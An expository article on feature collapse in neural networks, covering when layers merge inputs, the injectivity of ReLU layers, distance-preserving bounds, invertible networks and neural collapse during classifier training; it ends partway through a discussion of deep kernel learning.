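# Feature collapse in neural networks: when layers stop telling inputs apart

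## What is feature collapse, and what would it mean for a network to stay injective?

Feature collapse is a fault in which a neural network gives inputs it should distinguish the same internal state, or states too close for the difference to be useful. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes it through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. If two photographs produce the same list at some layer, every later layer computes the same thing for both, so the network has to produce the same output.

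The name comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. They wanted a classifier that could reject out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike its training data, and worried that the network would map such inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Other researchers have since used the name for different things. Much of the confusion comes from not distinguishing whether two inputs have exactly the same features from whether their features are far enough apart for some method to use the difference. A network can give every input different features and still be useless to a method that needs a larger gap between them.

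### Layers, states and collisions

The first layer of a network applies a function f₁, the second applies f₂, and so on up to fₙ. These functions are the layer maps, and the whole network is their composition, F(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))…). The representation, or internal state, of an input x at layer k is the output of the first k layers, eₖ(x) = fₖ(…f₁(x)…). This notation follows *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025).

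A map is injective on a set of inputs if it sends different inputs to different outputs. Two different inputs form a collision at a layer if they have exactly the same representation there. In a near-collision, the representations differ, but by too little for the method in use to tell them apart. For example, an exact decoding algorithm may distinguish representations that differ by one part in a million, while a comparison of noisy measurements may not. The separation margin of a set of inputs is the smallest distance between the representations of any two of them. For a finite set, it is zero exactly when there is a collision.

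### Why a collision lasts

The composition F is injective on a set of inputs exactly when f₁ is injective on that set and each later layer map is injective on the states that reach it.

To prove this, suppose F is injective and layer k sends two states u and v, which came from inputs x and x′, to the same output. Then eₖ(x) = eₖ(x′). The remaining layers start from identical numbers, so F(x) = F(x′). Since F is injective, x = x′, and therefore u = v. Conversely, if no layer merges two different states that reach it, different inputs stay different through every layer, so F is injective.

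A network can be injective even if one of its layers is not injective on all vectors, because each layer only has to be injective on the vectors that reach it. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The example starts with a layer ReLU(Wx), whose weight matrix W is chosen to make the layer injective, and applies ReLU again to the output. The second ReLU is not injective on arbitrary numbers, since it turns both −1 and −2 into 0. But the first ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the second changes nothing and the network stays injective.

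The rule also implies that once an early layer maps two inputs to the same vector, no later layer can separate them. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) proves a result of this kind for networks that take two elements of a finite group, such as the hours of a clock under addition. Suppose the embedding, the vector that represents each hour at the input, records only the remainder after division by 4. Then 1, 5 and 9 o'clock get the same vector, so the network receives identical inputs for 1+1, 1+5 and 1+9, although the right answers are 2, 6 and 10. Over the whole twelve-hour addition table, no network built on this embedding can get more than a third of the sums right, regardless of its depth, width or training time.

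Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the same thing would happen in a language model if two words in its vocabulary had identical embedding vectors. Any two prompts that differed only by swapping those words would have the same representations throughout. They also apply the rule to the last-token state, the model's representation at the final position of the prompt. This state is a function of the full state at any earlier layer, so if different prompts always end in different last-token states, their full states must differ at every layer too.

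At each layer, a language model holds one vector per position in the prompt, and later layers can move information from one position to another. Two prompts may therefore have the same vector at one position in a middle layer but different vectors there in a later layer. A collision is permanent only if everything the later layers read is the same for both prompts.

Skip connections, paths that carry an earlier state around one or more layers and then rejoin the main path, need the same care. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) uses them to build a network that can run backwards. Each block splits its state into two halves, a and b. Leaving aside some reshuffling, it outputs b and a + G(b), where G is a stack of ordinary layers that may merge any number of states. Since b is unchanged, we can undo the block by computing G(b) again and subtracting it to recover a. Collisions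 inside G do no harm because the skip path still holds b. The composition rule still holds, provided that "state" includes the skip path as well as the main one.

A skip connection does not guarantee injectivity, though. An ordinary residual block outputs x + g(x). If training produced g(x) = −x on some region, the block would map every input in that region to zero.

### The answer depends on the set of inputs

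Whether a network is injective depends on which inputs are considered. ReLU on its own merges all negative numbers but keeps positive ones distinct. In *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024) generalise this point to ReLU layers, whose injectivity depends on their weights, their bias (the constants subtracted before ReLU) and the domain of the input data. A layer that is not injective on the whole space can still be injective on a ball or a sphere, where normalised data often lie.

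Injectivity is even easier to achieve on a finite set of inputs, where a layer can reduce the dimension without merging any of them. Suppose a layer reduces two pixels, p and q, to the single number p + √2·q. If p and q could be any real numbers, the layer would merge whole lines of points. But pixels take whole-number values from 0 to 255, and because √2 is irrational, no two of the 65,536 possible pairs give the same result.

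Nothing is lost in the exact sense, but very different inputs can still produce nearly equal outputs. The pair (239, 0) gives 239 and the pair (0, 169) gives about 239.002, so a method that rounds to two decimal places cannot tell their states apart.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) describes the same situation in real networks. With a discrete set of inputs and strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, the map to any hidden layer is injective for all weights outside a set of measure zero, even if the deeper layers have fewer neurons. The network can store the differences between inputs in arbitrarily small variations of its state. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem for language models also covers a finite set, the prompts up to a fixed length, and holds with probability one. Neither result gives a lower bound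 on the separation margin.

### How much distance survives

To get a floor one needs a stronger property than injectivity. A map h is bi-Lipschitz on a set of inputs if there are two fixed positive numbers, L₁ and L₂, such that for every pair x, x′ in the set

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′).

Here d is the distance between inputs in the outer terms and between representations in the middle term. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the representation. The lower bound keeps distinct inputs distinguishable after the mapping, as *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) explains. The upper bound alone does not prevent feature collapse. As van Amersfoort and colleagues note, a constant function satisfies it for any L₂ but maps every input to the same representation.

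Whether a map is bi-Lipschitz also depends on the set of inputs. On a finite set, every injective map is bi-Lipschitz for some L₁, because the smallest ratio of output distance to input distance among finitely many pairs of distinct inputs is above zero. Only the size of L₁ is therefore of interest, and in the two-pixel example it can be no more than about seven millionths. The requirement is much harder to meet on the whole of continuous space, where Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, prove that no map to a space of lower dimension can be bi-Lipschitz.

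This guarantee weakens with depth. If each layer keeps at least 80% of the distance between any two of its inputs, two layers together guarantee at least 64%, and twenty guarantee at least 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

The standard guarantee for residual networks assumes that the g in each block x + g(x) multiplies distances by at most α. The skip path carries the original difference between two inputs, and g can cancel at most a share α of it, so the block multiplies the distance by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, state the result for a stack of blocks, where the lower bounds multiply together and so do the upper bounds. With α = 0.2 and 20 blocks, two inputs at distance 1 may end up anywhere between about 0.012 and 38 apart. Liu and colleagues allow α = 1,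 which makes the lower bound zero, so distinct inputs are no longer guaranteed to stay apart. A later restatement, in *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025), requires α to be strictly below 1.

The 1.2% is a worst case. A pair reaches it only if all 20 layers shrink the distance between the same two inputs by the full amount, and a given network may do far better. Still, a network can be provably injective and have a provable floor that is too low to be of much use.

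The i-RevNet is an example of an injective network that is close to collapse. Jacobsen and colleagues took its fully invertible version and measured how strongly it responds to small changes of a photograph in each independent direction. Of about 150,000 such directions, the 1,000 strongest accounted for 80% of the total response (the sum of squares), and the 10,000 strongest for 97%. The network shrinks changes in nearly all the other directions almost to zero. Its explicit inverse still recovers the input with a relative error of about three parts in a million, because the computation adds so little noise. Someone who measured the same states with more noise would lose most of those directions.

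### What different authors call feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used "feature collapse" to mean that a network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, a later paper from the same group (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), illustrates this with two clusters of training points in a plane and a grid of unrelated points around them. An unconstrained network squashed the plane onto a single line, which put a marked point from an unrelated area on top of the training data. By this definition, two training photographs of the same breed of dog can be mapped to the same features without feature collapse.

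Jimenez and Katzfuss define feature collapse without reference to familiarity, as distinct inputs mapping to identical feature vectors, which is a collision. Later they describe the vectors as "nearly identical". The difference is harmless for estimating uncertainty from distances between states, which is their purpose, but it affects whether the input is recoverable in principle.

In *Feature Collapse*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023) use the term for a network giving the same feature to parts of an input that play the same role, which they regard as good. For example, two different patches of grass play the same role in recognising a scene, so a network that has learned what grass is should give both the same feature. They prove that this happens in a simple language task. Because it merges parts of an input, such as patches or words, it differs from neural collapse, in which each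 class's training examples shrink towards one point in a classifier's late layers.

*MotionJEPA* (2026) uses "feature collapse" to mean the loss of particular properties. In its experiments, a small network called a probe is trained to predict properties of a scene from an image embedding. The error is scaled so that 1 is no better than guessing the average. For a comparison method, the error was about 1 or higher for every property in three tasks, except sky colour in one task. A probe's failure is at most evidence that different scenes have nearly the same embedding, since it cannot show that two embeddings are equal.

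Self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled data by giving related views of the same thing matching embeddings, can fail more drastically by giving all inputs nearly the same embedding. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) call this complete collapse in *LeJEPA*. They distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which embeddings leave some of their dimensions unused. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) found dimensional collapse in a model with 128-dimensional embeddings. Every input can still have its own embedding in this case.

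In the broad sense, feature collapse means that inputs that should be told apart get identical or nearly identical representations. This covers both the accidental collapse that worried van Amersfoort's group and the collisions of Jimenez and Katzfuss. It doesn't cover Laurent and colleagues' patches of grass unless someone needs to tell one patch from the other.

### Why some merging is wanted

A classifier must give the same label to thousands of different photographs of dogs, ignoring differences in lighting, background and camera angle. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a widespread belief that deep networks succeed by discarding such variation step by step.

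The i-RevNet keeps all information about the image until the final averaging and projection onto classes, so exact merging can wait until then. One version had an error of 24.7% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. This matched a standard residual network, but the i-RevNet needed 181 million parameters rather than 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters had an error of 26.7%. A classifier can therefore avoid collisions in its hidden layers if it is larger or somewhat less accurate, but the squeezed directions show that it still shrinks many differences between inputs almost to zero.

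Training labels can't determine which differences between inputs a network can safely ignore. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give a small example with two input numbers, both usually near zero, and a label that depends (apart from occasional noise) only on the sign of the first. The most accurate classifier ignores the second number completely. Given the input (1, 1000), a network that has dropped the second number produces the same state as for (1, 0) and classifies the input with full confidence. If the second number is a medical measurement, the network has missed a warning sign, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network was right to ignore it. The training data would look the same in both cases.

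## Which kinds of layer can merge two inputs?

A network can merge two inputs only if one of its layers does, so we can check one kind of layer at a time. Below, "injective" means injective on all vectors of the right length unless we name a smaller set.

### Linear maps and one-to-one activations

Most layers start with a linear map. They multiply the input x, a list of n numbers, by a matrix W with m rows, one per output, and usually add a constant vector, the bias. Convolutions, which slide a small filter over an image, are linear maps too.

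A linear layer with an m × n weight matrix W merges two inputs x and x′ exactly when W(x − x′) = 0. The layer is therefore injective exactly when W has rank n, meaning n linearly independent rows. W cannot have rank n if m < n, so a layer whose output has fewer dimensions than its input always merges some inputs. If m ≥ n, independent random weights from a normal distribution give W rank n almost surely. The smallest singular value of W is then the smallest factor by which the layer multiplies the distance between two inputs.

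The layer then applies an activation function to each number separately. A one-to-one activation merges nothing, so the layer is injective exactly when its linear part is, as Furuya, Puthawala and colleagues (2023) note in *Globally injective and bijective neural operators*. Common one-to-one activations include tanh, which squeezes all numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero.

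Activations such as leaky ReLU and tanh never map two different numbers to the same output, but they can map them to nearly the same output. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 shrinks differences between negative numbers to 1% of their size, and tanh(10) and tanh(11) differ by less than four billionths.

### ReLU and the directed spanning set

ReLU is not one-to-one because it sets every negative number to zero, so a ReLU layer is injective only if its other outputs supply the information this loses. In the layer ReLU(Wx), a row of W is active for an input x if its product with x is zero or more. W has a directed spanning set with respect to x if the active rows span the input space, meaning that every input vector is a weighted sum of them. Puthawala and colleagues showed that the layer is injective exactly when W has a directed spanning set with respect to every x.

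A layer with two-dimensional inputs and the weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) merges the points (−1, 1) and (−2, 1). The first point has products −1, 1 and −1 with these rows, so the layer outputs (0, 1, 0). The second has products −2, 1 and −1, so the output is the same. At both points, only the row (0, 1) is active, and one row cannot span a plane. The layer loses the horizontal coordinate everywhere in the left half of the plane. Adding the row (−1, 0) separates the points, because the outputs become (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 2).

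In general, the layer merges x with a nearby input if the active rows at x do not span the space. Some nonzero vector r is then perpendicular to all of the active rows, so moving from x along r leaves their outputs unchanged. The inactive rows have strictly negative products with x, which stay negative if the step is small enough, so their outputs remain zero.

Conversely, suppose the condition holds everywhere and two inputs a and b give the same output. Let w be a row that is active at their midpoint. If its output for a and b is positive, then w·a = w·b, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. If its output is zero, then w·a and w·b are both at most zero, but their average is at least zero, so both are zero. Either way, w·(a − b) = 0. This holds for every row active at the midpoint, and these rows span the space, so a = b.

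An injective ReLU layer with n inputs needs at least 2n outputs. If x is not perpendicular to any nonzero row of the weight matrix, at least n rows must have positive products with x, and at least n must have positive products with −x. No row can be in both groups, so there must be at least 2n rows. A square ReLU layer, which has as many outputs as inputs, therefore always merges some pair of inputs.

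A layer with 2n rows can still merge two inputs. If the fourth row in the example were (1, 1) instead of (−1, 0), only (0, 1) would be active at (−2, 1), as before. Puthawala and colleagues prove that with exactly 2n rows, the layer is injective only if the rows consist of n independent vectors and a negative multiple of each. They built an image generator whose convolution filters came in these opposed pairs. On two datasets of faces, it scored about as well as an ordinary generator on standard quality measures.

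With a bias, a row is active wherever its product with x plus its bias is zero or more. Haider and colleagues show that the criterion otherwise stays the same. Rows with a negative bias can help, contrary to a stricter lemma by Puthawala and colleagues. For example, a layer with one input x and the outputs ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(2 − x) is injective, because the second output distinguishes all inputs up to 2 and the first distinguishes all those above 2. Without the first row, whose bias is −1, the layer would merge all inputs above 2. The minimum of 2n outputs still applies, because far from the origin a fixed bias does not affect which rows are active.

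### Frames and the distance a ReLU layer keeps

Haider and colleagues connect this condition to frame theory, which studies how well a redundant set of vectors represents a space. Vectors φ₁, φ₂, … form a frame if there are positive numbers A and B such that, for every x,

A‖x‖² ≤ Σ ⟨x, φᵢ⟩² ≤ B‖x‖².

A finite set of vectors is a frame if and only if it spans the space, so a ReLU layer is injective exactly when its active rows form a frame at every input. The frame bound A measures how well those rows span the space.

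In *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval*, Freeman and Haider (2025) use this to guarantee how much of the distance between any two inputs a layer preserves. A now stands for the lowest such bound that the active rows have at any input. The largest fraction of the distance that the layer is certain to preserve lies between ½√A and √A. Puthawala and colleagues had proved a guarantee of √A/√(2m), where m is the number of outputs, which weakens as the layer gets wider. With 1,000 outputs, the older guarantee is about 2% of √A and the newer one is 50%.

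The injective four-row layer in the plane has A = 1. It sends (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are 2 apart, to (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which are √2 apart. This pair keeps 71% of its distance, and no other pair keeps a smaller share. An injective ReLU layer therefore need not be close to collapse, and how much distance it keeps depends on how well its active rows span the space.

### How wide must a random ReLU layer be?

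Before training, a network's weights are usually random. At any one input, each row of a random Gaussian matrix is active with probability one half, so slightly more than 2n rows are enough for injectivity near that input. Injectivity across all inputs is harder because every direction must have enough active rows. Any n Gaussian rows are almost surely linearly independent, so the layer is injective if at least n rows are active in every direction.

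Puthawala and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to show how a layer with 2.1n rows can merge inputs. They took the direction opposite to the average row, where fewer than n rows tend to be active. Mixing digit images with this direction produced inputs that could not be recovered from the layer's output, because infinitely many other inputs gave the same output.

A random layer needs at least about 4n outputs. For the first slightly fewer than 2n rows, there is very probably a direction in which all of them are inactive. The remaining rows, roughly m − 2n of them, are independent of this direction, so about half of them are active there. That half has to contain at least n rows, so m has to be at least about 4n.

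Finding the exact ratio took several years. Puthawala and colleagues proved that for large n, layers with up to 3.3 outputs per input are almost never injective, while those with at least 10.5 almost always are. Other mathematicians then used integral geometry to predict a threshold of about 8.34. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023) refuted this in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* by proving that any ratio above about 7.65 suffices. They treated the number of active rows as the energy of a physical system and looked for its minimum. The replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, put the threshold between 6.6979 and 6.6982. Stojnic (2024) used a different technique in *Injectivity capacity of ReLU gates* and got about 6.70.

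Xie (2026) proved in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* that there is a single sharp threshold and that the physicists' formula gives it. The proof places the threshold between 4 and 7 outputs per input, and evaluating the formula numerically gives about 6.698. A random ReLU layer with 1,000 inputs thus needs about 6,700 outputs to be injective, while a carefully constructed one needs 2,000. Few practical layers expand their input nearly that much, so a typical ReLU layer at the start of training is not injective on the whole space. The theorem covers Gaussian weights without bias and does not apply to trained weights.

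A deep network doesn't have to multiply its width by 6.7 at every layer, because each later layer receives only the outputs of the one before, which are a small subset of all vectors. Puthawala and colleagues prove that after an injective network has widened an input of n numbers, a random matrix can reduce the output to 2n + 1 numbers, almost surely without merging any two inputs. A network that takes 100 numbers can therefore repeatedly expand and shrink back to 201.

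By the same idea, an injective network can approximate any continuous function with at least 2n + 1 outputs as closely as desired on any bounded region. This includes constant functions, so an injective network can map every input in the region to within a millionth of the same point, which is collapse for nearly every practical purpose.

### Checking a given ReLU layer

Checking for a directed spanning set at one input only requires finding the active rows and computing their rank. Checking every input is hard because the rows divide the space into regions with different active sets, and the number of regions can grow exponentially. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, even if each row has at most two nonzero weights. Given a region where the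 active rows do not span the space, one can quickly verify that the layer is not injective, but no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The proof translates a problem about directed graphs into a ReLU layer. Each node gets a number, with one node fixed at zero, and each arrow gets one output, the positive part of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. For any ordering of the nodes by their numbers, the arrows that point one way output zero. The layer is injective exactly when the remaining arrows connect all the nodes for every ordering. Deciding whether some ordering leaves the nodes disconnected is NP-hard.

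Froese and colleagues also give an algorithm whose search grows as (n + 1)ⁿ for n inputs, with the number of outputs contributing at most a polynomial factor. This is about 26 billion cases for 10 inputs, and the search is infeasible for the hundreds of inputs of a typical layer. The result concerns the worst case, though. A layer built from opposed pairs of rows is injective by construction, and Haider and colleagues offer numerical methods that can certify that some layers are injective on a bounded set of inputs.

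### Pooling, downsampling and normalisation

Pooling layers summarise small blocks of an image. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each block, so the blocks (3, 1) and (3, 2) both give 3. Average pooling takes the mean, so (1, 3) and (2, 2) both give 2. It is a linear map with fewer outputs than inputs, and because it weights all pixels equally, it gives some different images exactly the same output even when their pixels are whole numbers.

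Strided convolutions, for example, shrink an image by applying their filters only at every second position. Many networks also double the number of channels, which are the separate numbers stored at each position. This turns a 32 × 32 image with 16 channels, or 16,384 numbers, into a 16 × 16 image with 32 channels, or 8,192 numbers, so the convolution must give the same output for some pairs of possible inputs. The i-RevNet instead shrinks the image by moving each 2 × 2 block of positions into four separate channels, which keeps every number.

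Normalisation layers rescale numbers to a standard range, and whether they can merge two inputs depends on where the scale comes from. Batch normalisation uses averages over a batch of examples during training, but afterwards it normally rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. Puthawala and colleagues point out that this is one-to-one unless the learned scale is zero. Weight and spectral normalisation rescale the weights rather than the inputs, so they do not merge inputs either.

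Layer, instance and group normalisation compute the mean and spread from the input itself and then remove them. Layer normalisation sends (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) to exactly the same output, about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). It sends (2, 4, 6) to almost the same output, with a slight difference because the formula adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With the common value of 0.00001, the outputs for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) differ by about seven millionths in the first and last positions. The output therefore keeps no information about the mean and only this tiny difference due to scale. A skip path around the normalisation can preserve both.

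### Why a small residual branch cannot merge inputs

Recall that a residual layer F(x) = x + g(x) keeps at least a fraction 1 − c of every distance if g multiplies distances by at most c, its Lipschitz constant. This follows from the triangle inequality:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c)‖x − x′‖.

If c is below 1, the right-hand side is positive for any two different inputs, so the layer cannot merge them.

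Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) use this in *Invertible Residual Networks* to run such layers backwards. They recover x from y = x + g(x) by starting with y as a first guess and repeatedly replacing the guess z with y − g(z). Each round multiplies the error by at most c. For g(x) = −x/2 and y = 1, the guesses 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... approach the correct answer, 2. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) applies the same argument to attention layers.

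The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With g(x) = 5x, the layer multiplies its input by 6, which is injective even though c = 5.

Behrmann and colleagues trained residual networks on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with and without a limit on the Lipschitz constant. They could reconstruct the inputs from the constrained networks but not from the ordinary ones. On the simpler MNIST digits, an ordinary network was also invertible. A failed reconstruction does not prove that two inputs collided, because the repeated guesses used to reconstruct an input can diverge even if the layer is injective, as they do when g(x) = 5x.

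The constraint lowers accuracy somewhat. Each branch had three convolutions, and the experimenters limited the factor by which each convolution could stretch distances. With a limit of 0.9, the network's classification error on CIFAR-10 was 6.78%, compared with 6.69% without a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the error rose to 8.71%. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) attributes such drops in accuracy to weakened gradients, which make a constrained network less expressive.

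The looser limit, 0.9, gives a very weak guarantee. With three convolutions at 0.9, c can be as high as 0.73, so each block is guaranteed to keep only 27% of the distance between two inputs, and the 54 blocks together only about 2 × 10⁻³¹ of it. With a limit of 0.5, the whole network is guaranteed to keep about 0.07%. The real networks must have kept far more than the 0.9 limit guarantees, because ordinary computer arithmetic could not have recovered images from differences that small.

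### Reversible networks and unstable inverses

Reversible networks need no limit on their branches because the layout of each block makes it injective. The i-RevNet uses additive coupling, which adds a function of one half of the state to the other half. Affine coupling also rescales the half that changes, turning the halves a and b into a and b·s(a) + t(a), where s is never zero. This can be undone by computing s(a) and t(a) from the unchanged half, then subtracting t(a) from the other half and dividing the result by s(a).

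A network can be injective in exact arithmetic and still be impossible to invert on a computer. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol et al., 2020) gives an example with two numbers in which every block multiplies the second by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After eight blocks, second numbers that started 1 apart are 10⁻⁸ apart, too close for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to distinguish reliably. Running the blocks backwards divides by 0.1 eight times, which multiplies any rounding error by 100 million.

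The Lipschitz constant of the inverse limits how far a rounding error can grow. Additive coupling has a fixed limit as long as the function it adds has a finite Lipschitz constant. Affine coupling has no single limit that covers all inputs, because changing a changes the scale s(a), and the effect on b·s(a) grows with b.

This can make a model fail only on unfamiliar images. Behrmann and colleagues tested a Glow model, an image generator that uses affine coupling, by running images forwards and then backwards through it. The model had been trained on CIFAR-10 and reconstructed CIFAR-10 images with a mean error of 0.00006. The error was infinite for all images of pure noise, 37% of texture images and 25% of photographs of places. A Residual Flow, which uses residual layers with a Lipschitz limit, never produced an infinite error, although its mean error on CIFAR-10 was larger, at 0.03.

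Classifiers can lose invertibility even on the kind of image they were trained on. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The smallest singular value is the factor by which the network scales small changes in the direction it shrinks most. Of the two penalties, one discourages large responses to small changes, in both the forward and inverse directions. The other adds, with a small weight, the objective used to train generators such as Glow. This objective penalizes very small singular values.

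| Coupling | Penalty | Test accuracy | Reconstruction error | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | none | 89.73% | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| Affine | none | 89.07% | infinite | 0.0000000000019 |
| Affine | on large responses | 89.47% | 0.00096 | 0.096 |
| Affine | generator objective | 89.71% | 0.0013 | 0.035 |

Without a penalty, the affine classifier shrank some differences by a factor of about 500 billion. Adding either penalty made it invertible in practice without lowering its accuracy, so the classifier did not need such extreme shrinking to classify the images correctly.

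## Why does training push different inputs together?

A network's layer types determine which inputs it could merge, but whether it brings them together depends on its weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a number called the loss, and several common losses are lower when certain inputs have similar states. Usually the states only need to be close, and they become exactly equal only in a limit or at an ideal optimum.

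### Neural collapse in classifiers

A classifier usually ends with a linear layer that turns the state before it into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked this last state in image classifiers that went on training after they had classified almost every training image correctly. Across three architectures and seven datasets, they found four trends, which they called neural collapse:

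1. The states of training images from the same class shrink towards their mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and the widest equal angles possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches −1/(C − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and ten classes end up about 96° apart.
3. The weights that the last layer uses for each class line up with that class's mean.
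4. The classifier's decisions approach a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

Only the first of these brings inputs together. One way to measure it is to split the total variance of the states into the variance between the class means and the variance within the classes, and to calculate

within-class variance / total variance.

Suppose the state is a single number, which is 1 and 3 for two photographs of cats and 7 and 9 for two of dogs. The class means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5. The within-class variance is 1 and the between-class variance is 9, so the ratio of within-class to total variance is 1/10. If further training moves the states to 1.9, 2.1, 7.9 and 8.1, the within-class variance falls to 0.01 and the ratio to about 0.001. Papyan and colleagues used a related measure. For a single number, it is the within-class variance divided by the between-class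 variance and then by the number of classes, so here it falls from 0.056 to 0.00056.

### Why the loss keeps falling after the errors are gone

The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. With two classes it equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the right class's score minus the other class's score. The network classifies the input correctly whenever m is above zero, but the loss is still 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. It stays above zero at every finite margin, so further training can always reduce it.

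Training can lower the loss by evening out the margins within a class. If two photographs of dogs have margins of 2 and 6, their average loss is 0.065. If both have a margin of 4, it is 0.018, because raising the smaller margin reduces the loss much more than lowering the larger one increases it. For any number of classes, cross-entropy is a convex function of the state when the last layer is fixed, so moving every example of a class to the class mean never raises the average loss.

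Squared error, another common loss, penalizes differences between outputs of the same class even more directly. The average squared error of a class's outputs equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance, so any spread in the outputs adds to the loss. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* studies neural collapse with this loss.

Both arguments apply only to differences that change the scores. If two states differ in a direction that has no effect on the last layer's output, bringing them together along that direction doesn't lower the loss. Papyan and colleagues also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which somewhat discourages these differences too, since a network needs weights to produce them.

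Much of the theory of neural collapse treats the last states of the training examples as free variables, as if the earlier layers could put them anywhere, as Laurent and colleagues point out. It shows which arrangement the loss favours, but not whether a particular network can reach it. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), whether neural collapse arises depends on the loss, on how the optimisation proceeds and on whether the network has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. (The "model collapse" of that title is a different problem, in which generative models deteriorate by training on their own output.)

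Neural collapse often, but not always, accompanies better accuracy. Papyan and colleagues found that training beyond zero error raised test accuracy in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. It lowered accuracy in the other three, including two of the three networks trained on ImageNet. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings where more collapse on the training data coincided with worse test performance.

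### Does neural collapse make a network non-injective?

Papyan and colleagues describe zero within-class variance as a limit that the states approach as training continues. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) likewise notes that the signs of collapse appear before the training error reaches zero and then strengthen gradually. At any finite time the variance can be small but positive. In the example above, the ratio fell to about 0.001, yet all four photographs still had different states. If the variance were exactly zero, all training images of a class would have the same last state, and the network would not be injective on its training set.

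The variance ratio is also a poor measure of whether a particular pair of inputs collides. A class with the states 1, 1 and 4 has positive variance even though two of its members collide, and a class with tiny variance may have no collisions. A ReLU or pooling layer can give two training images exactly the same state at any stage of training, which is unrelated to the limit.

A method that needs a certain distance between states can fail well before the states become identical. In the example, the states for the two cats start 2 apart and end 0.2 apart, so a measurement with an error of 0.5 could tell them apart at first but not at the end.

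Neural collapse also describes what happens to training examples. The 2022 paper on its limitations found that a ResNet-18, a standard residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that measurements of feature layers in deep networks do not support the idea that each class collapses to a single point. This need not contradict Papyan and colleagues, who measured a trend in the last layer, on training images, over 300 or more passes through the data. Those measurements do not show how far the shrinking extends into earlier layers.

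The limit does not determine where inputs unlike the training data land. A photograph of a truck shown to a classifier of cats and dogs could land on the mean for dogs, halfway between the two means or far from both. The nearest-mean rule would give it a label in every case, so the position of such inputs matters for estimating uncertainty.

### The complexity penalty in deep kernel learning

In deep kernel learning, a different objective pushes inputs together. The method combines a network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at a new input from the values at known ones. The Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function that gives the assumed correlation between the values at two inputs, which is usually higher when the inputs are closer. The network f first maps the inputs x and x′ to features, and the kernel k then compares those features by computing k(f(x),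 f(x′)).

Training adjusts the network and the kernel together to maximise the log marginal likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the training values y:

log p(y) = −½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant.

Here K is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of the N training inputs, σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix and the bars denote a determinant. The second term measures how well the model fits the data. The first term is the complexity penalty, which is smaller when the determinant is smaller.

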